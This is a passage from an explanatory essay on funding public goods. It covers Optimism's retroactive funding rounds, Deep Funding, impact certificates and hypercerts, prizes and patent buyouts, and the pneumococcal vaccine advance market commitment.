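The quorum also changed how applicants behaved. A project short of the 17-vote quorum had a reason to lobby every voter, while one sure of reaching it had a reason to approach only its fans, because a lukewarm vote would lower its median. In a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each from applicants. Several people involved compared the round to a popularity contest.

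Voters also had far too many projects to assess. Of 1,594 applicants, 643 reached the vote, and the median voter spent 16 hours on the round, enough for about 90 seconds per project. Voters could publish lists of recommended awards for others to copy, but most of the 20 most-used lists gave no clear reasons for the amounts. Awards again varied fairly little between projects. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, compared with a median of 45,000. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 full-time Ethereum developers, received the most, but only about 6,000 OP per person, while the 112 people who applied as individuals averaged 15,000.

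### Voting on metrics

Round 4 rewarded applications that ran on Optimism's technology, which publicly records every transaction. Voters chose how much weight to give 16 measures of use, such as the fees an application generated, rather than choosing projects as before, and software calculated the awards. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that voting took an average of two hours instead of 16. The top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money, and the median award fell to 13,000 OP. Of the voters who answered a survey, 71% thought weighting measures was more accurate than reviewing projects one by one.

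However, they rated their satisfaction with the results at only 4.8 out of 7. Ten of the 16 measures depended on a test of whether a user was a person or a bot. Some voters thought the test excluded too many people, and others thought it let in too many bots. It also failed to recognise most users of a newer kind of application that gives each person a fresh address with no history.

The choice of measures also caused trouble. Four used a logarithmic scale, on which 1,000 transactions score 3 and 10,000 score 4, so the busier project earns only a third more for ten times the activity. It became clear in discussions late in the voting that many people hadn't understood this. Others complained that voters could see how each project scored and work backwards to weights that favoured the projects they liked, which would make it a vote on projects after all.

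### Experts and non-experts

In Round 5, voters went back to judging projects. Optimism randomly assigned each voter to one of three technical categories, each with 20 to 30 projects, few enough to read about. It also tested whether experts would vote differently from other voters. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 5*, an algorithm scored people's expertise from their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By this measure, 56 of the 111 voters were experts, including 27 guests whom Optimism had invited for their high scores.

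In *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Cervone found that experts largely agreed on which projects were best but disagreed about how much they deserved. Non-experts agreed less about the best projects and spread their money more evenly. Experts made up 17 of the 22 voters with the most unequal awards, while non-experts made up 21 of the 36 with the most equal awards. The program go-ethereum, which many computers use to run the Ethereum network, received about 235,000 OP and would have received 146,000 more if only experts had voted.

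After seeing both sets of results, about 80% of the voters surveyed preferred the experts'. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the experts were more accurate. Optimism called the experts a treatment group and the non-experts a control group, but it couldn't assign expertise at random. People who scored highly because they write this kind of code may also favour the projects they use at work. In the research category, where results are hardest to judge, the two groups voted most alike and the awards were spread most evenly of the three categories. Cervone suggests that even experts may have struggled to tell those projects apart.

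Overall, this was the flattest of the first five rounds. The lowest-ranked project received 37,000 OP, more than 70% of the projects in round 4 received. Voters wanted this, at least when they filled in their ballots, since 80% of them gave something to every project in their category. Many gave small projects 1% or 2% and hesitated to give any project more than 10%. That habit rewards teams for splitting their work into several applications, as some did. It also works badly with the median, which protects a round from a cheat who gives everything to one project but gives just as little weight to the few experts who are right that one project deserves far more than the others.

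Voters in round 6, which rewarded work on Optimism's governance, were more selective. Open Source Observer found that only 12% of them gave something to every project in their category. Optimism still considered the final awards too similar.

### Voting on algorithms

Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, written after five rounds, concludes that people are good at saying which of two projects was more valuable but bad at saying how much more. Data can cover every project, but it only measures things that can be counted and misses qualities that an expert would recognise. The report also finds that very large rounds turn into popularity contests.

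These lessons are plausible and come from people who watched the rounds closely, but they rest mainly on voters' feedback and the pattern of the results. Nobody had an independent measure of each project's value to compare with the votes, and the organisers acknowledged that they couldn't yet show that the method produced better outcomes than other funding.

Optimism decided to start from data and have people correct it. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* describes replacing the median of the voters' assessments with a weighted sum:

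score = w₁ × metric₁ + w₂ × metric₂ + …

In Optimism's Season 7, voters chose between complete scoring systems, with one vote for applications and another for developer tools. *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* (Cervone, 2025) describes the three options in each vote. The options for applications gave different weights to current use, growth since the previous month, and retention, which is the lower of the two months' figures. If one application rises from 100 users to 140 while another falls from 200 to 150, the first scores higher on growth (a gain of 40 against a loss of 50), but the second scores higher on current use (150 against 140) and retention (150 against 100).

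The voters chose "Goldilocks", which emphasises retention. For developer tools they chose "Arcturus", which favours tools that many other projects depend on. Arcturus passes credit through a network of links between applications, developers and tools, so a tool can earn money when successful applications use it. Optimism planned to apply both systems each month from February to July 2025 and revise them in response to comments.

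This partly addresses a problem that also affects Shapley values, which is that somebody has to choose what counts as value. In Season 7 the voters made that choice openly, but they still depended on the designers to write good options and on having data for the work they wanted to reward.

### Deep Funding

Deep Funding, another experiment that Buterin supports, asks people only for comparisons and leaves the rest to software. It is meant to pay the makers of software that other Ethereum software relies on, which can include thousands of small libraries. Gitcoin describes the original design, which works roughly as follows:

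1. The organisers draw a graph linking each major Ethereum project to the software it depends on.
2. Human jurors look at pairs of projects and say which contributed more, and by what multiple.
3. Competitors submit models that assign a share of credit to every link in the graph.
4. The models that best match the jurors' answers determine the payments.

The first version covered about 30 major projects and 5,000 dependencies. In later versions, each major project also has an originality score, the fraction of its money that it keeps. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a 2026 update from the organisers, gives an example with $350,000 to distribute. A project with a weight of 10% is assigned $35,000. If its originality is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share the remaining $7,000.

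The same method can divide $12,000 among tool A and applications B and C. If B and C have equal weights, each is assigned $6,000. With an originality score of one third, B and C each keep $2,000 and pass the rest to A, which receives $8,000. These amounts are exactly the Shapley shares. With a score of 80%, B and C keep $4,800 each and A receives only $2,400. The amount that goes upstream therefore depends largely on the originality score, and the jurors have no formula for setting it.

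kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer who helped design the process, analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and measured how often they agreed. The dependencies ranged from critical components to minor utilities, and two jurors who compared the same pair chose the same one 89% of the time. For the major projects they agreed only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure comes from 60 pairs, so the true rate could be barely better than chance. People may be good at ranking projects only when they are very different, but much of the money depends on comparisons between similar ones. Jurors who took longer didn't make noticeably better decisions, although the analysis had to infer their thinking time from the gaps between votes.

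The models can predict these judgments to some extent. Live Bitcoin News reports that the winner of one contest had an error score of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for a model with no useful information. But the contests score models against the jurors' judgments, so reproducing the jurors' mistakes improves a model's score.

A trial in late 2025 used about 700 comparisons of 45 code repositories. The organisers received 30 models and used the winning one to divide the money. They also tested a prediction market, in which traders bet more than $10,000 on what the jurors would decide. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three lost a small amount. The organisers supplied about $44,000 to keep the market running and got back about $38,000, so the forecasts cost them roughly $6,000.

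For a $350,000 round that was still open at the 2026 update, the organisers let market prices set the payments. The winning model from the trial helped choose which projects could take part. Traders can buy a token for each project that pays more the more original the jurors judge the project to be. If a project pushes the price of its own token up to $1 and the jurors settle on 80%, anyone who paid more than 80 cents loses money. The organisers argue that attempts to cheat therefore create profits for honest traders.

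That defence requires enough honest traders with enough money. At the time of the update, people had placed only $1,500 of trades in a market that was due to divide $350,000. A project that raised its weight by one percentage point would gain $3,500, which might easily exceed its trading losses. The amount of money the organisers supply also matters, because too much stops prices from moving and too little makes them swing wildly.

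Deep Funding still relies on a small committee. Three people decide which of the jurors' comparisons are argued well enough to count. Jurors are also hard to recruit, since they receive little beyond recognition. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes an AI model that the developer of a newer voting tool built to help jurors by suggesting weights. This may save time, but if jurors follow the suggestions, their answers become a weaker check on the competing models.

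### Other funders

Retroactive rounds have spread beyond Optimism, partly because Gitcoin turned software from round 3 into a free tool that other communities could use. By March 2026, the blockchain projects Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network had also used the method, according to Owocki. Filecoin had given out more than a million of its FIL tokens in this way.

Gitcoin has combined retroactive payments with grants. In a round that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, it gave some teams money in advance and had three judges score the finished work. paul2 and Oba-One (2026) explain the payments in *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. They used the scores to calculate each project's fair share of the whole budget, subtracted any grant it had already received, and divided a retroactive pool of $40,000 in proportion to the remainders. The pool covered about 75% of each remainder, so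 Prosperity Pass, which had received no grant and had a fair share of $11,269, got $8,485.

This is close to "impact = profit" in practice, and it gives teams without a grant a chance to be paid. But it can't recover an overpayment. Another project, Gas Killer, had received $10,000 in advance. Its fair share was $4,436 based on the judges' scores, so it got nothing more, but it kept the $10,000.

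## Trading claims on future rewards: impact certificates

Gitcoin could not recover its overpayment to Gas Killer because it had made the grant and the later payment in separate transactions. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, suggested treating grants and later payments as purchases of the same thing, which he called a certificate of impact.

Under his proposal, anyone who does something good can declare that they own the certificate for it. They can keep it, sell it or split it into fractions. Users treat owning a certificate as equivalent to having done the deed themselves, and try to collect certificates for as much good as possible. A buyer should accept a certificate only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate covers the same work. A foundation can buy before the work starts, which amounts to a grant, or afterwards, which amounts to a prize.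 It can also buy part of the certificate early at a discount and more later.

Impact certificates deal with double-counting by giving people a single certificate to divide. Victoria and the two organisations that influenced her could each truthfully claim credit for her $1 million gift, but their shares of its certificate can't add up to more than 100%. If several people did the work, they negotiate their shares, as business partners do with profits.

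Prices would also let people compare ways of doing good. Suppose certificates for preventing one case of malaria sell for $60. A charity that can prevent a case for $40 has a reason to expand, and one that spends $80 would do better to buy certificates. A funder that mainly cares about something else can buy a cheap malaria certificate and resell it to someone who values it more. All of these buyers can wait for the results instead of predicting them.

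A weakness Christiano saw is that everyone who prevents a case of malaria can charge $60, including people who would have done it for $10 or for nothing. Similarly, if physicists produce useful cosmology as a by-product of their own research, cosmology funders who buy the certificates may get no extra cosmology for their money. He guessed that enough cheap opportunities go unused to make buying certificates worthwhile, but offered no measurement.

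In *$10k of experimental EA funding* (2015), Christiano and Grace offered to buy certificates for finished projects in ten rounds of $1,000. In the first round, they bought 50% of a blog post about donation matching for $600 and 3% of the work of organising a set of parties for $400 (The Impact Purchase, *Impact purchase first round results*, 2015). At these prices, the whole post would be worth $1,200 and all the organising work about $13,300.

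The comparison is only as good as the judgments behind it. *Impact Purchase* (2015) describes the second round, in which the buyers valued the founding of a community group in Melbourne at $70,000 and bought one seventieth of it. To get that figure, they had to decide how much of the local community's good work was due to the formal group, and they settled on 10% based on "a vague intuitive feeling for the situation". Certificates let contributors to one project settle their own shares, but somebody still has to guess how much of the result the project caused.

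### Adding investors

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a version modelled on venture capital:

1. A founder divides the certificate for a planned project into shares and offers them for sale.
2. Investors promise to buy shares on condition that other investors cover the rest of the cost. Without this condition, they might pay for most of a medicine factory that nobody ever finishes.
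3. The founder uses the money to do the work.
4. If the project succeeds, a retro funder decides what the result is worth and buys the shares.
5. Each investor receives a part of the payment in proportion to their shares. If the project fails, the shares are worthless.

Suppose a project costs 20, and a retro funder would pay 100 for success and nothing for failure. The funder thinks the chance of success is 10%, which makes the project's expected value 10, so it refuses to give a grant of 20. An investor who knows the founder well thinks the chance is 30%. She expects the shares to pay 30 on average, so she buys them for 20 and the project goes ahead.

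If she is right, ten projects like this cost her 200 and three of them succeed. The retro funder pays her 300, exactly what it thinks the three results are worth, so all the gain goes to her. The funder can keep some of the gain by offering less. She breaks even at a price of about 67, which is the cost of 20 divided by the 0.3 chance of success. Any price between 67 and 100 leaves both better off.

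If the funder's estimate was correct, only one project in ten succeeds. The funder pays for that success, and the investor gets back 100 of her 200 and loses the other 100.

The scheme therefore depends on investors who can predict better than funders. Dawn Drescher, whose GoodX project set out to build such a market, thinks investors will often predict better because they far outnumber funders. A founder is more likely to have a friend who invests than to know someone at one of the half-dozen large foundations in the field.

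Drescher also points out that better predictions are worth little when success is already likely. Suppose a bednet distribution costs 20, and a funder gives it a 90% chance of success while an investor gives it 95%. The expected cost per success is about 22.2 by the funder's estimate and 21.1 by the investor's. That leaves 1.1 for them to share, and arranging the sale could easily cost that much. In the example with 10% and 30%, the expected cost per success falls from 200 to 67.

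The law may keep out some of the best-informed investors, such as founders' friends. A lawyer told Alexander that shares in a certificate are unregistered securities. In the United States, founders can sell those to accredited investors. Alexander describes these on Astral Codex Ten as more or less anyone earning over $200,000 a year, and many founders' friends earn less. Drescher hoped that regulators would treat certificates as consumable goods, like wine ordered before it is bottled, but had no firm legal answer.

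Each certificate also has to cover a single plan. Suppose investors pay $1 million for a malaria project in Senegal that produces $5 million of benefit, and other people later pay $9 million for an expansion that fails. If both groups hold shares in the same certificate, the first investors own a tenth of it and receive $500,000. They lose half their money even though their project produced benefits worth five times its cost. Selling a separate certificate for the expansion avoids this.

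### Who keeps the surplus

Some projects are so obviously good that investors add no information. If everyone knows that a project costing $1 million will produce $5 million of benefit, the first people to buy shares at cost can resell them for almost five times as much. An auction would give that gain to the founder instead, but then money meant for charity would enrich founders. If a founder sells half the certificate to cover the costs and later sells the other half for the same amount, buyers pay twice what the project cost.

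On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers having investors bid the smallest share they would accept for investing $1 million. If the winning bid is 21%, a retro funder who values the result at $5 million pays the investor $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79% as a mark of credit, and funders agree never to buy it. Alexander admits this is "kind of a hack".

Drescher's simpler answer is that a retro funder doesn't have to pay what a result is worth to it. Alexander had worried about an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary engineer's salary but whose work the big foundations might value at $10 million a year. Drescher replies that if $300,000 is enough to attract another researcher of the same quality, the foundations will offer that amount.

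This works for a funder with few rivals. But Alexander's ideal market has many independent funders, so that investors don't depend on any one funder's plans. Competition between those funders would push the price back up towards $10 million. A single dominant buyer can keep prices low, but investors then have to trust it to go on buying.

### What the buyer owns

Supporters of impact certificates disagree about what a certificate gives its owner. On the original view, selling a certificate transfers credit for the project's impact to the new holder (EA Forum, *Certificate of impact*). Christiano and Grace therefore asked people to sell only if they would be willing to undo the good their project had done for the same money.

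Alexander objects that some credit can't change hands. If a biologist cures malaria, Harvard might offer her a job because she has shown that she is a brilliant scientist, but it wouldn't offer that job to whoever bought her certificate. He also expects people to be angry if a teenager in Kenya builds a water pump for his community and a billionaire buys the certificate and claims to have built the pump.

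Hoffman raises a different objection in *Minimum viable impact purchases* (2016). If a seller accepts exactly enough money to make up for losing the good she did, she ends up no better off, so she has no reason to sell. He suggests selling only the credit that normally goes to a project's funder, while the worker keeps hers.

In his example, someone would have paid $30,000 in advance for a year of research that turned out twice as valuable as expected, so the price doubles to $60,000. The buyer pays two years later than a grant-maker would have, and interest at 8% a year raises the price to $69,984. This price is easier to work out than the value of the research to the world, but it relies on common sense about what the research should have cost.

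Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, moved part of the way towards this by letting researchers sell up to half the credit for their work. If he valued Alice's output at $300,000 and she sold 30% of the credit, she would receive $90,000 and then count only 70% of the impact as her own.

Drescher wanted certificates to give only a right to payment. If six people write an essay together and enter it for a prize, they can agree to split the money without settling who deserves the moral credit. The large foundations Drescher had in mind as buyers care about what their money changes and have little interest in looking virtuous.

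The price a buyer should pay depends on which of these views is right. Suppose the project that cost 20 has succeeded, and a philanthropist values the result at 100. If the certificate transfers all the credit, she should pay up to 100, the same as she would pay to bring about the result herself. If it transfers only the funder's credit and the project had a 30% chance of succeeding, Hoffman's method gives 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67 before interest. If it is only a right to payment, its value depends on what a retro funder will pay, however much good the project did. Nobody should pay more than 80 when the funder has offered 80, and the certificate is worth nothing if the funder has shut down and no other is likely to appear.

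A foundation that cares only about what its money changes has another reason to ignore credit. The work is already finished, so buying the certificate can do good only by encouraging future work, and the foundation should pay whatever price encourages enough of it.

### Hypercerts

A certificate's buyer needs to know that nobody else has sold the same thing. Christiano's proposal relied mostly on trusting the issuer. The researcher David Dalrymple introduced hypercerts, an attempt to describe each piece of work precisely enough for others to check.

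The original hypercert design has six fields: who did the work, what they did, when they did it, the kind of impact covered, the period of that impact, and the rights the owner gets. Hypercerts' *A Consistent Impact Space* gives the example of two certificates for a contributor to IPFS, a file-sharing system. One covers the last three months of 2013 and the other the first three months of 2014, so they don't overlap even though the contributor and the kind of work are the same.

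The design forbids overlapping certificates, but the software can't prevent them. Someone could issue a certificate for "IPFS" on one blockchain and a certificate that gives the web address of the IPFS code on another. The remedy is to make certificates searchable so that evaluators can spot and report such conflicts.

In the newer documentation, tags describe the work more exactly. One certificate might cover all IPFS work in the programming languages Go or Rust, and a second might cover all IPFS work in neither. But each community chooses its own tags, and Hypercerts' *Defining Work Scopes* says that "Non-overlap is not enforced by the protocol." In practice, preventing overlap depends on a shared vocabulary and on buyers checking for it.

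Hypercerts have since moved away from trading. An earlier pitch, *Funding for Impact, Not Intention*, described funders buying fractions of certificates after the work was done and claiming the impact. In 2025 the project rebuilt its system on AT Protocol, the network behind the social media site Bluesky (Hypercerts Foundation, *December 2025*, 2025). Hypercerts' *Core Data Model* now records who did the work, what they did, when and where. Contributors can add weights for their shares, but the model has no method for choosing the weights. Another version of the documentation lists rights instead of location.

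Tradable tokens are still only a plan. Hypercerts' *Funding & Value Flow* would let a project turn each record into a token only once. This would stop the project from selling one record twice, but not from writing a second record of the same work in different words.

In 2026 a hypercert is therefore mainly a public record that other people can add measurements, evaluations and funding receipts to. Ma Earth, a crowdfunding platform for land restoration, uses hypercerts in a round for 100 projects with $500,000 of matching money. Protocol Labs Research stores grant applications as hypercerts. Both uses could make it easier to see who has funded what, but neither tests whether a market in claims can find good projects.

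### Shares set by bargaining

When several people are essential to a project, *Impact Purchase* recommends treating them as one group, paying for the total result and letting them negotiate. In its example, two people can each put one unit of effort into a joint project whose value is the square of the total effort. Together they produce 4, while one person alone would produce 1, so each has a marginal contribution of 3. Each could instead produce 2.5 with the same effort elsewhere.

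If a payer gives each of the two contributors 3, both join the joint project and the payer spends 6 on a result worth 4. They could have produced 5 by working separately. If they have to divide the 4 themselves, at least one of them gets 2 or less and prefers to work elsewhere. The Shapley value would also give each of them 2, but to calculate it, the payer would have to know what each could have achieved alone on the joint project, while the contributors only have to agree on a split.

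Even some critics of these markets like the idea of dividing credit explicitly. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* supports experimenting with this, despite the main objection stated in its title.

Bargaining can still go badly for people who are easy to replace. Suppose a payer will give 12 for a certificate signed by the maker of software tool A and the builder of at least one of two applications, B and C. If B's builder asks for 2, the Shapley share, C's builder can offer to sign for 1, and the two can keep undercutting each other. Both have already done the work, so either would rather accept a tiny payment than get nothing, and A's maker can keep almost all of the 12.

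The result changes if the builders of B and C refuse to sign separately, or if the payer requires all three signatures. The table assumes that parties who need each other equally split the money equally.

| How they divide the 12 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| A signs with either B or C | Almost 12 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| B and C bargain as one | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All three must sign | 4 | 4 | 4 |

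C added nothing to what A and B could do, but in the last row its builder gets as much as A's maker because any of the three contributors can block the sale. So a payer who leaves the split to the contributors still influences it by deciding whose signatures to require.

The outcome also depends on when the negotiation happens. If it happens before anyone builds an application, and each application costs 1 to build, neither builder will accept less than 1. A's maker signs with one of them, and the other has no reason to build a duplicate. In this case bargaining works better than paying Shapley shares afterwards, which would give the second builder 2 for adding nothing. Bargaining works worse if the builders have to build before negotiating, because they can foresee that A's maker will use each one's offer to push down the other's price, so neither may build anything.

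Free software can reverse these positions. If A's maker has already given everyone permission to use the tool, B's builder doesn't need to ask before releasing an application. If a payer then accepts the signature of B's builder alone, A's maker gets nothing. Drescher's rules would have required issuers to name everyone with a legitimate claim, but somebody would still have had to decide whether the maker of a free tool has such a claim.

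Negotiating separately over thousands of upstream libraries would be unworkable, and a single holdout could block the sale. Contributors can instead sign a contract that sets a formula for dividing any later payment. They could use the Shapley value, but calculating it would require the figures that bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

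## Fixing the target and the reward in advance: prizes and purchase commitments

Anyone who buys an impact certificate early has to guess which results a later funder will reward, and how much it will pay. A funder can make both guesses unnecessary by announcing the target and the reward before the work starts. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate.

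Economists recommend fixing the target and the reward in advance when a funder can describe success but doesn't know how to reach it. With a prize, Netflix only had to test finished programs, whereas a grant would have required it to pick a team and judge its plan. People it had never heard of could enter, and it owed nothing to those who failed. Because the test and the sum were already fixed, there was little to argue about once somebody passed.

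That last advantage depends on clear rules. In the eighteenth century the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The inventor of the marine chronometer, an accurate ship's clock, had great trouble claiming the prize.

### What the funder needs to know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. His main lesson is that the best choice depends on who knows what:

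- A research contract suits a funder that knows as much as the researchers about the costs, the chances of success and the value of the result. It can hire the right number of teams and tell them what to do.
- A prize suits a funder that knows what success would be worth, when researchers know more about how to achieve it.
- A patent suits cases where inventors know more than the funder about what is worth inventing. Customers decide what the invention earns, so no official has to value it, or even imagine it, beforehand. In return, the public pays monopoly prices.

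Contracts have an advantage over prizes because a prize can attract too many teams. Suppose a solution is worth 100, and each team that tries costs 20 and has an independent 50% chance of success. Two teams have a 75% chance between them, and a third raises it to 87.5%. The third team adds only 12.5 of expected value but costs 20, so a funder that knew these figures would hire two. But if it offers a prize of 100, four teams will enter, because each can still expect to win about 23. A prize of 60 would attract exactly two, but the funder would need to know the costs and the chances of success to set it, and with that knowledge it could have hired two teams by contract.

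Governments often know too little even to set a target. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of this literature, concludes that public rewards are most useful for easily defined inventions with a high social value. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise argue that these methods can be ranked only for particular kinds of creative work. Spulber (2014) is more critical in *Prices versus Prizes*, arguing that market prices for inventions provide signals that guide inventors, and that the usual argument for replacing those prices with government prizes is flawed.

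### Letting rivals set the reward

A funder that can't value an invention in advance could promise to set a fair reward later, but may then be tempted to underpay. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. A year later it stopped paying, sued for the money he had already received and had him arrested, although the next legislature reversed the decision. By contrast, in 1839 the French government bought the patent on Louis Daguerre's photographic process in exchange for pensions for him and his partner, then made the process free to use almost everywhere. Photographers around the world quickly adopted and improved it.

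Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposes a way to repeat the French purchase without relying on either the inventor or an official to name the price:

1. An inventor who is willing to sell a patent asks for an auction, and other companies submit sealed bids.
2. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent would earn a private owner. It multiplies this by a fixed markup and offers the inventor the result.
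3. The inventor can accept the offer or keep the patent.
4. After buying a patent, the government usually lets everyone use the invention. In a small, random share of cases, it sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid.

The random sales give companies a reason to bid carefully, since they may have to pay. The markup is included because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. Kremer cites evidence that the social return on research is at least twice the private return, so he suggests a markup of at least 2.

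Suppose four companies bid $100 million, $90 million, $80 million and $70 million for the patent on a drug. Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, here $80 million. If past auctions show that patents are typically worth 1.25 times the third-highest bid, the government values this one at $100 million and offers the inventor twice that, $200 million. Usually the government bears the full $200 million, and any company can then make the drug. If this patent is one of the few chosen for sale, the highest bidder buys it for the second-highest bid, $90 million, and the government's cost falls to $110 million.

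The markup also helps when inventors know more about their patents than bidders do. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between 50 and 150. Without a markup, inventors accept an offer only when the patent is worth less than the offer, so bidders bid 50 to avoid overpaying, and inventors keep their patents. With a markup of 2, bidders can safely bid the average value of 100, because an offer of 200 attracts every inventor.

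Kremer considers collusion perhaps the main weakness. An inventor could bribe companies to bid high, since they would rarely have to pay what they bid, so he uses the third-highest bid. In the drug example, one fake bid of $300 million raises the offer from $200 million to only $225 million, and two raise it to $250 million. But three raise it to $750 million, so Kremer adds other safeguards, such as a ceiling based on the drug's sales. In *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (2014), Galasso, Mitchell and Virag base the payment on market data from before and after the buyout. In their model, some form of buyout is the best policy in a wide variety of cases, even if inventors can inflate their sales.

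When inventions are worth more together than apart, buying their patents separately can count some of the value twice, as undivided credit does. Suppose two patents are worth 10 each alone but 100 together. Once everyone can use one of the inventions, the patent on the other is worth 90. If bidders expect the government to buy both separately, they will bid about 90 for each, or 180 for a pair worth 100. Kremer proposes that the government buy such patents together, but the owners must then agree on how to split the payment.

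Bids in the auction reflect only what a monopoly would earn. Companies might bid almost nothing for exclusive rights to a public dataset that thousands of people find useful, and doubling a tiny bid still produces a small payment. Kremer accepts that auctions are unsuitable where there are few bidders or patents offer little protection. He suggests that the government could instead pay for each use, based on an official estimate of the benefit. This is close to retroactive funding by metrics, and someone again has to choose the value.

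### One winner or several

A prize organiser also has to decide whether the first team to succeed gets everything, and whether to tell teams how their rivals are doing. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, show that when nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, offering one winner a large prize and announcing every success immediately may not produce the most effort.

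In this illustration of their two-period example, two teams compete for $108,000 over two months. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is, a team that works for a month has a two-in-three chance of solving it that month. A month's work costs a team $8,000.

Suppose both teams work for the first month and fail. If the organiser tells them that both failed, each concludes that the chance of a solution existing has fallen to one in ten. Another month's work then has a one-in-fifteen chance of success, which is worth at most $7,200, so both teams give up.

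Now suppose the organiser reveals nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all the teams that succeed. A team that has failed knows only about its own failure, so it puts the chance that the problem is solvable at one in four. Another month gives it a one-in-six chance of success. If it succeeds, it will probably share the prize, and its share will average $60,000. The month's work is therefore worth $10,000 on average, and the team keeps going.

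| Design | Value of a second month to a team that has failed, when its rival has failed too |
|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | At most $7,200 |
| Public, shared | At most $7,200 |
| Hidden, winner takes all | At most $6,000 |
| Hidden, shared | $10,000 |

Hiding the results and sharing the prize raises the chance of getting a solution from about 44% to 49%. Neither change works alone. If the organiser shares the prize but makes the results public, two announced failures are just as discouraging. If the organiser hides the results but still gives everything to the first winner, a team gets paid only if its rival has failed, so it has to plan as if that has happened. With sharing, a rival's success would be partly good news, because it would mean that the problem is solvable and half the money is still available.

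In Halac and colleagues' full model with two teams, the hidden, shared prize is better if a team that knew its rival had already succeeded would still find half the prize worth pursuing. Otherwise, the public prize for one winner is better. With more teams, the best design may be to stay silent until a certain number have succeeded, then announce that they have so that the rest stop.

The hidden contest wastes some work, since teams carry on after someone has found a solution, so it best suits results worth much more than the prize. The model also assumes equally capable teams and a funder who needs only one solution. If everyone already knows the problem is solvable, there is no reason to hide anything.

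### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and designed for the strains common in rich ones.

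That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 on these terms:

- A manufacturer promised to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine paid this price.
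- The target was 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised a quarter of that, or 50 million doses, was entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.
- It received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on about the first fifth of its supply.

Such a manufacturer would get $7 a dose for roughly 107 million doses and up to $3.50 for the other 393 million, an average of at most $4.25. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who had helped to design the scheme, explain in *Advance Market Commitments* why the fund rewarded promised capacity. With a simple bonus per dose, a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

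WHO wrote the minimum requirements for the vaccines, covering matters such as strains, age groups and dosage. An Independent Assessment Committee, rather than the manufacturers, then decided whether each vaccine met them. A separate panel of experts appointed the committee's members and checked for conflicts of interest. The committee unanimously approved GSK's vaccine in April 2010 and Pfizer's that August.

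Supply of pneumococcal vaccine grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's final evaluation, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved about 700,000 lives.

Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), published by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The scheme's design was partly responsible. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an independent evaluation, explains that UNICEF, which handled the purchasing, held back some contracts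 to attract a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded less than they might have. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, didn't enter the market until 2020, five years later than planned. It received 5% of the $1.5 billion, and Pfizer and GSK received 82%.

### How much did the commitment cause?

The vaccines saved many lives, but the donors deserve credit only for what would not have happened without their $1.5 billion. The money's effect was different for research, supply and use.

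There is little sign that the commitment sped up research. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late development when an independent expert committee chose pneumococcal disease as the target, and Boston Consulting Group found that both arrived about when the companies had expected before the commitment. The final evaluators also found no evidence of faster research on other new vaccines, though they credit the commitment with encouraging multi-dose vials, which cut costs. Even the Serum Institute's work can't be credited to the commitment alone, because it had separate grant funding.

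The evidence on supply is better. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in production capacity. They had planned at least part of this before the launch, but Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies expanded further because of the commitment.

To estimate how the advance commitment affected use of the pneumococcal vaccine, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi funded over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi countries, coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

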